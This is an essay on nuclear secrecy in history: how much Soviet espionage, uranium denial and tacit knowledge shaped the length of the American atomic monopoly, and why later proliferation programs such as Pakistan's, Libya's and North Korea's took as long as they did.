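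Fuchs was the most important of the spies. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to test, so they could not measure the properties that determine how a plutonium bomb must work. Holloway says that what Fuchs told them about one serious problem was entirely new to them. The museum's *Manhattan Project Spies* recounts that in the spring of 1945 Fuchs drove his courier, Harry Gold, to a bridge in Santa Fe and took plans for the bomb out of his briefcase. Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, later told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American design because they were under pressure to be quick.

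The less senior spies were useful partly because Moscow could check Fuchs's information against theirs. A single source can exaggerate or be a double agent, and Beria was quick to suspect both. Haynes considers the combination of a senior scientist, a junior one and a machinist ideal. Compartmentalization could keep Greenglass from learning much outside his own work, but it couldn't prevent his information from being more useful to someone who already had Fuchs's.

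The spies supplied mostly practical knowledge. Haynes argues that the theory was never much of a secret, and that the Soviets learned which of the many American approaches had worked and which were dead ends. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, is more cautious about the value of the spies' material, because the Soviets did not entirely trust it and repeated the work themselves. According to Carnegie Quarterly's account of Holloway's book, the Soviets would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without spying, instead of 1949.

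Groves's security service caught none of the spies at Los Alamos. Vetting should have given it a better chance of catching some of those elsewhere. Hiskey's former professors had told Army investigators that he was "an out-and-out Red", but the project took him on anyway. Investigators began to uncover the Los Alamos spies only after the war, when American codebreakers read Soviet cables that pointed to Fuchs. He confessed in 1950 and described Gold, who led the FBI to Greenglass. Hall had used a different courier, and nobody ever charged him.

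In Hiskey's case, secrecy also protected the spies. In 1944 Army investigators saw him meet a man they later identified as Arthur Adams, a GRU officer. The Army called Hiskey up for military service and sent him to a base in Canada near the Arctic Circle. During the journey an investigator found seven pages of top-secret notes in his luggage. The Army concluded that it could prosecute him, but a trial might have revealed the project, so it kept him isolated instead. Adams remained free. In June Moscow had received about a thousand pages on film and samples of uranium from him, and in August nearly four thousand more pages reached the Soviet program's overseers. That autumn the FBI watched him take a heavy suitcase to a Soviet official's car. The Army still did not want him charged with espionage, and he eventually escaped to the Soviet Union.

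### What the United States gave away itself

The United States showed everyone that an atomic bomb worked when it destroyed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. Kurchatov learned little physics from the bombing, because Soviet agents had already reported that the Americans planned to test a plutonium device in July. But Beria could suspect a stolen report of being a trick, whereas the bombing left no such doubt, and it made Stalin willing to spend more on a Soviet bomb. In May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria had asked for another 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee and made the bomb the state's highest priority.

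After the war, scientists who opposed tighter controls argued that the only real secret had been that a bomb could work. Wellerstein, replying to a reader, thinks the argument holds if secrecy was meant to keep the monopoly forever, since other countries' scientists can study the same nature. Generals like Groves had a more modest aim. They expected other countries to get the bomb eventually, and wanted them to spend more time and money rediscovering the industrial tricks that American engineers had found. On that view, much was still worth hiding after Hiroshima, even though the most important fact was out.

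The government then published some of what was still secret. Groves had realized that the project would have to account for its enormous spending, so he had asked the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write a history of it. The government released the Smyth Report, formally titled *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, within days of the bombing of Nagasaki.

Smyth named five ways of making fissile material that American leaders had considered about equally promising in May 1942. Three separated uranium-235, using centrifuges, diffusion or electromagnets, and two made plutonium in reactors, using graphite or heavy water. He also reported that a plutonium plant using heavy water instead of graphite would have needed extremely large quantities of it. So anyone who bought the report could learn that graphite was a serious option, a fact Szilard had fought to hide five years earlier. Smyth also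 repeated the project leaders' reasoning that if four methods all looked feasible to competent scientists, an enemy with enough time could succeed too.

The report left out how to build the bomb. Bernstein notes that it never mentions implosion, the plutonium weapon's detonation method, which Fuchs had disclosed to Moscow, and that it mainly revealed how hard the materials were to produce. That is still useful to a rival deciding where to put its money, although the Soviet Union could already get much of the same guidance from its spies.

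Official disclosure also made other information harder to keep secret. In the fall of 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who opposed scientific secrecy, set out to learn and publish how the bomb worked. They started from Smyth's report and, according to *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Physics Today, 2012), extrapolated into sensitive areas wherever their knowledge allowed. The War Department objected.

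In March 1946, John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*, had 18 letters and articles that their authors had withheld during the war. He argued for printing them because they contained nothing that the Smyth Report had not already indicated. Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as head of the project's declassification committee, agreed about most of the material but warned that a few items might still need cutting. He suggested that Tate consult the Army first. APS News found no record of whether Tate did. The April issue carried many of the papers, including those on the discovery of plutonium.

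## Why did the American atomic monopoly last four years?

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on August 29, 1949, a little over 49 months later. For much of that time, the Soviet Union was short of uranium or plutonium rather than information.

### What the Soviet program was waiting for

After Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee under Beria that could give orders to any ministry. Kurchatov, the scientific director, had already settled on plutonium as the main goal. He needed a small reactor to test the physics, a large one to make plutonium, a chemical plant to extract it, a metalworks to shape it, and a laboratory to design the bomb. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, uses Russian books and memoirs published after the Soviet collapse to date these steps.

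| Step | Date | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| First experimental reactor starts | December 25, 1946 | Uranium metal |
| Production reactor reaches full power | June 22, 1948 | Construction |
| Chemical plant delivers its first plutonium product | February 1949 | Reactor output and new chemistry |
| Metalworks finishes the plutonium core | Early August 1949 | Plutonium, after reactor breakdowns |
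| Bomb test | August 29, 1949 | Final preparations |

The experimental reactor, F-1, needed about 50 tons of pure uranium metal. In April 1945 the Soviet uranium mines employed 565 people, and donkeys carried ore down from the Pamir Mountains. By that August a Moscow factory could make sufficiently pure graphite, but Soviet plants worked out how to produce the uranium metal only between June and November 1946. They made it from about 100 tons of uranium compounds that a Soviet team had found in defeated Germany. Holloway says in his interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Kurchatov thought this find saved a year on F-1.

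Engineers began designing the production reactor in March 1946, without waiting for F-1 to run. About 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, built the reactor and its associated plants in the Urals. By the end of 1947, mines in Central Asia and Eastern Europe had supplied at least 335 tons of uranium, over seven times as much as F-1 contained, so ore was probably no longer the main limit. Turning it into reactor fuel may still have been difficult.

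After the reactor started, it kept breaking down, and its operators closed it for major repairs from January to late March 1949. (Holloway remembers the closure as lasting a year, which Shamberg's dates rule out.) The reactor turned only about 0.01 percent of its uranium into plutonium, or 100 grams per ton. At that rate, producing the 8 kilograms that inspectors now treat as a significant quantity would take 80 tons of uranium. In April 1949 the metalworks produced its first piece of plutonium metal, which weighed 8.7 grams.

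The Soviet bomb exploded within four weeks of its plutonium core's completion, which suggests that the rest of the weapon was more or less ready. Its designers were supposed to build prototypes by September 1947, so the delay in plutonium gave them almost two extra years.

Enriched uranium took even longer to produce. Machinery at the main enrichment plant began failing as soon as its first sections started up in 1948. Beria gave the staff three months to fix it and warned them to "prepare rusks", meaning food for prison. The plant still enriched uranium to only 75 percent uranium-235, but the planned bomb needed 94 percent. Engineers had to finish the enrichment in another plant with a 6,000-ton magnet, and the Soviet Union did not test a uranium bomb until 1951.

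The Soviet program was already four years behind when its first reactor, F-1, started at the end of 1946. Fermi's reactor in Chicago had first run on December 2, 1942, almost 49 months earlier. The gap was still 49 months at the first bomb test, because each country took about 32 months to get from its first reactor to its first test. The Soviet program had fallen behind because of the war, the low priority it had before Hiroshima, and the shortage of uranium. After 1946 it matched the wartime American pace, with the help of stolen information.

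### The attempt to buy up the world's uranium

The uranium shortage was partly deliberate. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill created the Combined Development Trust, which Groves ran, to take control of uranium supplies worldwide. It also bought thorium, which a reactor can turn into a fissile form of uranium. Although the Trust worked in secret, this was a policy of denial, like the later controls on chips.

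*Combined Development Trust* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014) describes how researchers prepared by going through tens of thousands of documents and compiling information on more than fifty countries. To hide the spending from Congress, the Manhattan Project passed tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account. In 1945 Belgium gave the Trust exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo.

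Groves also tried to keep German uranium from the Soviets. American troops removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area about to become part of the Soviet occupation zone, and American aircraft bombed a uranium metal plant near Berlin. According to Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013), Groves also used export controls from 1946 to stop the Soviet Union from buying vacuum pumps and heat-resistant steel.

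Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, a secret letter of December 3 to the Secretary of War, reported that the Trust's countries controlled 97 percent of uranium output "from presently producing countries." Later accounts often turn this into 97 percent of the world's known uranium, which is a much bigger claim. Groves's own figures for uranium still in the ground were less comforting:

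- Sweden had 40 percent of the large, lower-grade deposits that companies could soon develop commercially, and South Africa had the rest.
- Russia and Argentina had 65 percent of the large, poor deposits that someone might develop over ten years or more if cost did not matter.

Groves wrote that complete control was impossible. He also thought Russia probably could not use its own ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded."

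Stalin did disregard them. In 1947 the Central Asian mines processed 176,600 tons of ore to get 66 tons of uranium. Houghton faults Groves for not realizing that ore containing 1 or 2 percent uranium was good enough to start with, but the Central Asian ore yielded less than 0.04 percent.

The Soviets got much more uranium from Eastern Europe than from Central Asia. In 1946 they found very large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, in their zone of Germany. By 1949 East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland were providing 979 tons of uranium a year, compared with 200 from Central Asia. According to official figures cited by Holloway, over 600,000 people were working on the Soviet program in 1951. About 200,000 of them were in Eastern Europe, most of them mining uranium.

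The uranium embargo caused some delay, because F-1, the first Soviet reactor, had to wait for uranium metal. The delay would have been longer if the Americans had also found the 100 tons of uranium that the Soviet team took from Germany. Kurchatov estimated that this uranium saved a year on the first reactor. It probably saved less than a year on the bomb itself, because engineers were already designing the production reactor and the Eastern European mines were expanding.

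### How much time did the spies save?

The first official American estimate of how much Fuchs sped up the Soviet bomb came from Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, in November 1950. Dean put it at between one and two years, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950). He said that only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs "knew all about it." But Dean could not see Soviet records. The Federation of American Scientists later cited estimates of about two years for the atomic spies together. Holloway, who interviewed Soviet participants, estimated that the bomb would otherwise have come in 1951 or 1952, which implies a saving of 16 to 40 months.

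These figures are judgments, and none comes with a calculation. One way to check them is to identify which steps the stolen information could have shortened.

Espionage probably did little to speed up the first Soviet reactor, F-1. In July 1943 Kurchatov wrote that he had analyzed 237 reports from the United States, including 29 on graphite reactors and 55 on the chemistry of uranium. These may have helped him to settle on graphite, but he still couldn't build F-1 until he had enough uranium.

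Haynes makes a stronger claim about the plants in his interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. He says the Soviets did the work "at only a fraction of the cost, and a fraction of the time", because they could avoid American blind alleys. The claim about time can't be literally true, since the Soviet crash program took four years and Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, puts the American effort at three and a half.

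The Soviets still pursued many of the alternatives. They worked on graphite and heavy-water reactors, and on two ways of enriching uranium. They learned from spies and the Smyth Report that gas diffusion, the main American enrichment method, was practical, but nine Soviet institutions still had to compete to design the filters. The Soviet gas diffusion plant contributed nothing to the 1949 bomb. Haynes is more convincing if he means that a country ruined by war would have needed much longer without help.

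The spies are most likely to have saved the Soviets time on the bomb's design. Shamberg cites Russian publications that estimate that using the American design saved a year. The test would have come forward by less than that if the designers then had to wait for plutonium. But without Fuchs, they might well have finished after the plutonium was ready. He had told them that plutonium nuclei split spontaneously so often that the bomb would need implosion, in which explosives squeeze the core from all sides. The Soviets would otherwise have had to discover this problem in plutonium from their own reactor, and their chemists were still learning to extract the first milligrams in 1947. The designers would have started on implosion later, and would then have had to invent a design instead of checking and copying one.

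It therefore seems plausible that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. In that case, without spies it would have needed roughly 44 to 56 months to get from its first reactor to a bomb, instead of 32, which would not be surprising for a poorer country. The upper end of Holloway's range is harder to support from the timetable alone.

The Soviets gained less from the stolen material because they had to check it and keep it secret. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from. According to Carnegie Corporation (1995), he suggested promising lines of research in seminars, and his colleagues did the research themselves.

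This also makes the scientists' memories hard to use as evidence. In the 1990s two former intelligence officers, Pavel Sudoplatov and Leonid Kvasnikov, gave spies most of the credit for the Soviet bomb. Khariton did not deny copying the American design, but in 1994 he and his colleague Yurii Smirnov endorsed a statement by Russia's foreign intelligence service that Soviet scientists had made the decisive contribution and that intelligence had played a secondary part.

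Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* calls this a "bitter dispute". National pride was at stake because the dispute raised the question of whether Russia could catch up only by borrowing from the West. But many of the scientists had not known which ideas were stolen, so they could not say how much longer the work would have taken without those ideas. Their main point can be true even if Dean was right about the time, because Soviet scientists and engineers had to build the plutonium industry themselves.

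### What perfect secrecy would have added

If spying saved *s* months, then without it the monopoly would have lasted 49 + *s* months, an increase of *s*/49.

| Estimate | Months saved | Monopoly without spying | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, low end | 12 | 61 months | 24% |
| Dean, high end | 24 | 73 months | 49% |
| Holloway, if the bomb came at the start of 1951 | 16 | 65 months | 33% |
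| Holloway, if it came at the end of 1952 | 40 | 89 months | 82% |

On Dean's figures, perfect secrecy would have lengthened the monopoly by a quarter to a half. The most important assumption is that the Soviets were not waiting for uranium throughout, since spying would then have saved them no time. Uranium did limit them until late 1946, so the estimate holds only if the later stages would have taken longer without the stolen information. That is likely for the bomb's design and less clear for the plants.

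Dean's range may also be too low, because it accounts only for Fuchs. Perfect secrecy would also have stopped the other spies and kept the Smyth Report from being published. But the calculation assumes that tighter security would not have delayed the American bomb. If it had, the monopoly would have started later as well.

The sum measures what the United States lost through leaks. The delay from secrecy, as defined earlier, is the time the United States gained by keeping leaky secrets instead of publishing everything. The Soviet Union already had the bomb's design but lacked much of the industrial know-how. Published details of the American reactors at Hanford might have spared it some of the breakdowns of 1948 and early 1949. It would still have had to find the ore and build the plants, so the secrets that the United States did keep probably delayed the Soviet test by months, not years.

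An extra year or two of monopoly would have been more valuable than the early years, because at first the United States had very few bombs. According to Shamberg, it had two at the end of 1945, 13 in July 1947, 50 in 1948 and 250 about a year later. A longer monopoly might also have lasted until the Korean War began in June 1950. According to Haynes, when Stalin approved North Korea's attack, he cited the Soviet bomb as a reason not to fear an American nuclear response. But he also cited the Communist victory in China and an American speech that left South Korea outside the area the United States promised to defend, so he might have approved the attack anyway.

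A longer monopoly would not by itself have made the American lead decisive. The United States would also have had to take drastic action while the monopoly lasted, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that the West was not inclined to use the opportunity for a preventive war or risky expansion.

### Why most Americans expected longer

Gordin writes that nearly all the predictions President Truman received were wrong. Houghton's examples include a few that came close, mostly from scientists outside the government's inner circle.

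| Forecaster | When | Time to a Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report | June 1945 | 3 or 4 years | 2 to 14 months too early |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | 6 years | About 2 years too late |
| Irving Langmuir, chemist | November 1945 | 3 years | 9 months too early |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if done in complete secrecy | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Harrison Brown, plutonium chemist | Early 1946 | Possibly 3 years | About 6 months too early |
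| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | About 2 years too late |
| Arthur Compton, wartime head of the Chicago laboratory | May 1948 | At least 4 years, perhaps over 20 | At least 2 years 9 months too late |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | Nearly 4 years too late for the probable date |

Groves got much of his pessimism about Soviet industry from the companies that had built the American plants. Houghton (2014) writes in *(W)Archives* that Walter Carpenter, the president of DuPont, told a government committee in June 1945 that the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, even if they had the basic plans. DuPont had taken 27 months, with help from over 10,000 other companies. The Soviets also took 27 months from the start of design to a production reactor at full power, though Hanford was a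 much bigger plant.

James Rafferty, the vice president of Union Carbide, came closest to estimating how long secrecy could delay the Soviets. He thought they would need ten years to build a gas diffusion plant on their own, but as little as three if they stole all the necessary information. By that estimate, secrecy could delay the plant by up to seven years. Groves, by contrast, wrote in 1948 that the Soviets could not build a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent them complete blueprints in 1945. If he had been right, keeping the blueprints secret would have made no difference in that decade.

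Both of them underestimated Soviet engineers. Rafferty had allowed five years for the filters alone, the hardest part of the plant. The Soviets held a competition to design the filters in December 1945 and had the first sections of the plant running, though badly, in 1948.

Gordin points out that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates. Groves, unlike most of the scientists, knew about the uranium embargo. He was right that ore and industry would be the main obstacles, so the scientists' estimates were closer partly because they overlooked real causes of delay. But he misjudged how far Stalin would go to overcome those obstacles, with prison labor, seized factories and sacrifices by an already poor population. Houghton calls this mirror-imaging, because Groves assumed that the Soviets would have to do things the American way. Groves also seems to have ignored the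 spies, though he knew more about them than the other forecasters did.

The forecasts were often vague too. A forecaster might mean the time to a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile, and many kept saying "five years" as the years passed. Gordin notes that one of the CIA's two dates was five years after the first American bombs and the other was five years after its own memorandum. The CIA had no agents inside the Soviet Union who could have given it better information.

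The official Soviet plan called for prototype bombs in 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that the program would miss its dates. But Stalin had also given a more cautious forecast to Boris Chirkov, the director of the Central Asian mines. Stalin told him that the Americans expected the Soviet bomb in ten to fifteen years and would need about five years to build up their own arsenal. Kurchatov had assured the leadership that he could have a bomb within those five years if he got the uranium.

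## What slowed the countries that built the bomb later?

The Soviet case is hard to interpret because the Soviet Union had both excellent spies and a shortage of uranium. Later programs had different combinations of help and obstacles. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, Pakistan obtained stolen plans for enriching uranium, and Libya bought most of an enrichment plant along with blueprints for a bomb. If secrecy was the main obstacle, the countries that obtained the secrets should have finished quickly.

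*Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, by the political scientist Hymans, lists 17 countries that made a dedicated effort to build the bomb. Hymans dates each effort from when the country's leaders decided to pursue a bomb until the first successful test, the deployment of untested weapons, or the leaders' decision to give up. The table uses these dates for ten of the later programs.

| Country | Start | Outcome | Years | Outside help | Main obstacle |
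|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1946 | Test, 1952 | 6 | Veterans of the Manhattan Project | Building plants and relearning skills without American help |
| France | 1954 | Test, 1960 | 6 | A few veterans of Allied wartime research | Wavering prime ministers |
| China | 1955 | Test, 1964 | 9 | Soviet aid, later cut back | Loss of that aid, and political interference |
| India | 1964 | Test, 1974 | 10 | A Canadian reactor | Unclear, since it already had access to plutonium |
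| Libya | 1970 | Gave up, 2003 | 33 | Centrifuge kit and bomb blueprints | Could not make the equipment work |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Untested weapons, 1990 | 18 | Stolen centrifuge plans, foreign parts | A difficult centrifuge design |
| South Africa | 1974 | Untested weapons, 1979 | 5 | Little, since it developed its own enrichment process | Enriching uranium |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Gave up, about 1987 | 13 | Western training for its scientists | Scientists emigrated or opposed the bomb |
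| North Korea | 1980 | Test, 2009 | 29 | Pakistani centrifuges | Unclear, but its first test failed in 2006 |
| Iraq | 1982 | Stopped by war, 1991 | 9 | Foreign equipment | Enriching uranium, and bad management |

The choice of start and end dates can change these figures a lot. Hymans starts the Soviet program in 1945 and gets four years, but counting from Stalin's order of 1942 would give seven. A 2013 Carnegie Endowment review of the book says China succeeded after "about half a decade", although Hymans's own figure is nine years. France is listed at six years, but it took a little over five, from a decision on December 26, 1954, to a test on February 13, 1960. Pakistan did not test a bomb until 1998, and counting to that test would make its program 26 years long instead of 18. Differences of a year or two in the table therefore mean little, though large ones are still informative.

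### Britain after the McMahon Act

Britain is the best test of what happens when a country knows the secret but loses access to the people who keep it. British scientists had helped design the American bomb, but in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which ended the sharing of atomic information with other countries, including Britain. According to Hymans's *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, the restrictions forbade open discussion even of the number that describes how readily uranium splits.

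Britain tested its own bomb six years after the Act passed. Hymans correctly concludes that the Act failed to stop nuclear knowledge from spreading, but it could still have delayed Britain. The United States had taken only three years from the start date that Hymans uses. With American help, Britain might have closed some of that gap, though probably not all of it, because it was a smaller country with a damaged economy. The Act also kept the United States from sending fissile material abroad, so some of the delay came from a lack of material rather than from secrecy. A reasonable guess is that secrecy delayed Britain by between a few months and two years. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos still knew what they had learned there, so a country without such scientists might have been delayed longer.

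### The Nth Country Experiment

France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and American analysts began to talk about the "Nth country problem" because nobody knew how many others would follow. In the spring of 1964, the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California asked two young physicists to design an atomic bomb from published sources. The National Security Archive (2025) has collected the surviving records of this Nth Country Experiment.

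The two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, had only recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They were to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield that a small country could build in small numbers. They could run calculations on Livermore's computers, but they had to avoid classified information. Their supervising committee communicated with them only in writing, because an experienced designer's facial expression might have revealed whether they were on the right track.

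They finished a draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and submitted it for a hypothetical test in April 1967. They did not learn the result until after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly the size of the one at Hiroshima. They might have finished sooner if they had chosen the easier of the two basic types of bomb. They chose the harder one partly because they found the problem more interesting, and two reviewers pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results.

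Nobody built the bomb designed in the experiment, and the Department of Energy has blacked out the report's conclusions about whether the design was practical. The public evidence of success is Dobson's memory of what Frank said and brief official summaries. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not known, and they could read twenty years of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors.

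Even so, the records suggest that the design was a small part of the work. According to an estimate in an appendix, plants to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. One year of operation would therefore take roughly a hundred times as much labor as the design had. A country can also work on the design while it builds the plants, so keeping the design secret may not help the leader at all.

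By the late 1960s, secrecy about the design of a simple bomb could not have delayed a country with good physicists for long. The result doesn't apply to 1945, when much of the literature that Dobson and Selden used did not exist. It also applies only to a crude first weapon. The two physicists thought their own design was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

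### Skills that nobody can write down

Frank told officials at the briefings that many people after the war had believed in an atomic secret that someone could hand over "on a few pieces of paper", but that technical people thought real understanding was much harder to pass on. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) developed this view into a general argument about tacit knowledge, which is what people know how to do but can't fully explain, such as how to ride a bicycle. Explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words or symbols, and therefore copy and send (Physics Today, *Learning to build the bomb*). The paper argues that building nuclear weapons takes a lot of tacit knowledge, so each new country has to learn much of it again by practice. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that if every experienced designer retired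 without training a successor, the world would to some extent have uninvented the bomb.

MacKenzie and Spinardi summarized their evidence in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to go to Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. But the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, who simulated explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines. The designers insisted that the programs did not replace human judgment. Only a few dozen people in the United States had the full experience needed.

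The other main evidence is that the Soviet Union and Britain both took longer to copy the American plutonium bomb than the Americans had taken to create it. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's detailed description of the bomb, and Britain had people who had worked on it. Britain's copy also ended up significantly different from the original.

The total time a program took is a poor measure of how long its designers needed to acquire their skills, because Soviet designers spent much of their time waiting for plutonium and Britain had to build its own reactors before it could make any. The interviews are better evidence, but they concern people who design advanced weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that someone willing to take shortcuts could build a crude bomb fairly quickly, and they thought South Africa had to some extent done so.

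Their argument is compatible with the Nth Country Experiment, in which Dobson and Selden showed that a very small team could write down a design. They did not have to machine plutonium, cast explosives or run a reactor, and tacit skill probably matters most in that kind of work.

Tacit knowledge can prolong a lead without secrecy, because a rival would have to learn it by practice even if the leader published every document it had. The leader can protect this knowledge only by controlling where skilled people go and whom they teach, and the history of the centrifuge shows that this is hard to do.

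### How the centrifuge spread

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts outward, leaving the gas near the center slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant connects many of them in a "cascade". The United States tried centrifuges during the war and gave up. The Soviet Union got them to work after the war with the help of German and Austrian prisoners, including the Austrian scientist Gernot Zippe. After the Soviets released him, the US Atomic Energy Commission brought him to Washington in early 1957 to describe what he knew, according to the National Security Archive.

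By 1960 American officials saw that centrifuges might let a country enrich uranium for weapons in secret. The Secretary of State and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission tried to get Western European allies to classify their newest centrifuge research and restrict exports, though Brazil had bought several machines years before. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, the commission's staff already thought classification could limit only the latest advances. They therefore also wanted safeguards on exported centrifuges and controls on the uranium trade. Officials also worried that American secrecy would achieve nothing if the Dutch and West Germans kept publishing.

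*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) makes the most forceful case that such controls no longer work. Kemp, a nuclear engineer who had advised the State Department, studied how twenty countries developed centrifuges. He concluded that nearly any state could now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. Ordinary manufacturing had improved while the machine stayed the same, so a barrier that was real in the 1950s had disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges using resources that many developing countries could now match. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 countries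 had done it with no outside help.

Jenkins notes that Kemp thought controls could still force a country to develop its own machines, make it spend time on troubleshooting, and keep it from building the most efficient ones. Kemp also told MIT News' *3 Questions* that a state has to know how to run a research program, and that Libya and possibly Iraq had failed because they did not. But he claims that a competent state can soon get past the controls.

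Kemp estimated that countries working alone took two years on average to develop a simple centrifuge. The average includes some countries with strong industries, such as Italy and Sweden, and it covers only the time to a working machine. A bomb program must also get a large number of centrifuges to run together, which American studies recognized as a separate problem in 1960, and then make the bomb. Two years is therefore a guide to how quickly a country can overcome one technical barrier, and the whole program would take longer.

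### What Khan's customers bought

The best-known case of stolen nuclear technology is that of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He had access to classified Urenco designs in 1974 and left for Pakistan the next year, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. He later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of suppliers in several countries. If theft and trade could make the bomb easy to build, Pakistan and these three buyers should have found it easy.

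Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Khan's network slowed its customers down. The plans Khan stole were incomplete and partly wrong, and they described a machine that Urenco had already abandoned. They did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan gave up its plans for a simpler centrifuge to build Khan's, and had to redo its other enrichment plans as a result. Kemp estimates that Pakistan then took six years to develop the machine, compared with the usual two for a simple centrifuge.

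Khan's customers inherited these problems. Iran realized that the machine was poorly designed, but it could not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009. Libya bought a complete kit for an industrial enrichment plant and blueprints for a bomb. After Libya gave up its program, inspectors who came to remove the equipment found much of it still in its packing crates. An American commission, which Hymans quotes, warned analysts not to assume that a country able to buy the equipment could also assemble and run it.

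The network also exposed its customers, because they all used the same parts. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. In 2003 they followed a shipment from the factory and had it intercepted at sea. Knowledge of the machines later helped whoever sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant with the computer virus Stuxnet.

North Korea did better than the others. It chose a superior Pakistani centrifuge design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Montgomery acknowledges that this has helped it build a larger arsenal. But the bomb it tried to test in 2006 used plutonium, so the centrifuges did not make that test happen sooner.

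Montgomery is right that a stolen design can lead a country to a bad approach, but it is harder to prove that Khan slowed his customers overall. That depends on what they would have done alone, and Libya might well have done nothing. Pakistan had turned to foreign suppliers partly because its own industry struggled to make centrifuges, so it might not have built the simple machine in two years. Iran ended up with an enrichment industry, though a clumsy one.

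Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, takes the more usual view that Khan sped up the spread of nuclear weapons. In a discussion reported by the Carnegie Endowment (2010), he distinguished routine help with civilian reactors from "sensitive" help, which he thought much more dangerous. Sensitive help meant fissile material, the technology to make it, or bomb designs. By his count, which Montgomery cites, such transfers happened at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002. China, for example, benefited from Soviet help, although the Soviet Union reduced it as relations soured and in 1959 refused to hand over a sample bomb, according to the encyclopedia article *History of nuclear weapons*. China tested its own bomb five years later.

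The two views are compatible if the value of foreign help depends on how well the recipient runs its program. A well-run program can learn from imported technology and then do without it, as China did, but a badly run one may be unable to use the equipment it receives.

### Why later programs took longer

By the 1970s, countries seeking the bomb had access to far more published science and better equipment than the Manhattan Project had, so many experts expected the bomb to spread quickly. Hymans quotes two veterans of the American program who wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialized society with enough determination could acquire nuclear weapons in less than three years.

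Hymans's 17 cases show the reverse:

| Programs started | Number | Succeeded | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| 1970 or later | 10 | 3, with Iran undecided | About 17 years |

The difference in success rates is unlikely to be luck. Leaving out Iran, six of the 16 programs failed. If the starting date didn't affect success, there would be only about a 1 in 95 chance that all six failures would fall in the later group. Hymans reclassified a few countries, but this makes little difference. For example, he added Yugoslavia and dropped Argentina, and neither got a bomb.

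The difference in speed is much less certain because it depends on three countries. Pakistan took 18 years and North Korea 29, but South Africa took only five, less than Britain or France. It is also hard to tell failed programs from slow ones. Five of the six failed programs ended within 13 years, less time than Pakistan needed, so some of them might eventually have built a bomb if they had continued.

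Hymans blames bad management for most of the slowdown. In his account, the early programs worked because scientists and engineers could make decisions on technical grounds and national pride motivated them. Strong, rule-bound institutions deter leaders from interfering, but where one powerful man runs the state, interference is normal and gets worse the more he wants the bomb. Most of the later programs were in countries ruled this way.

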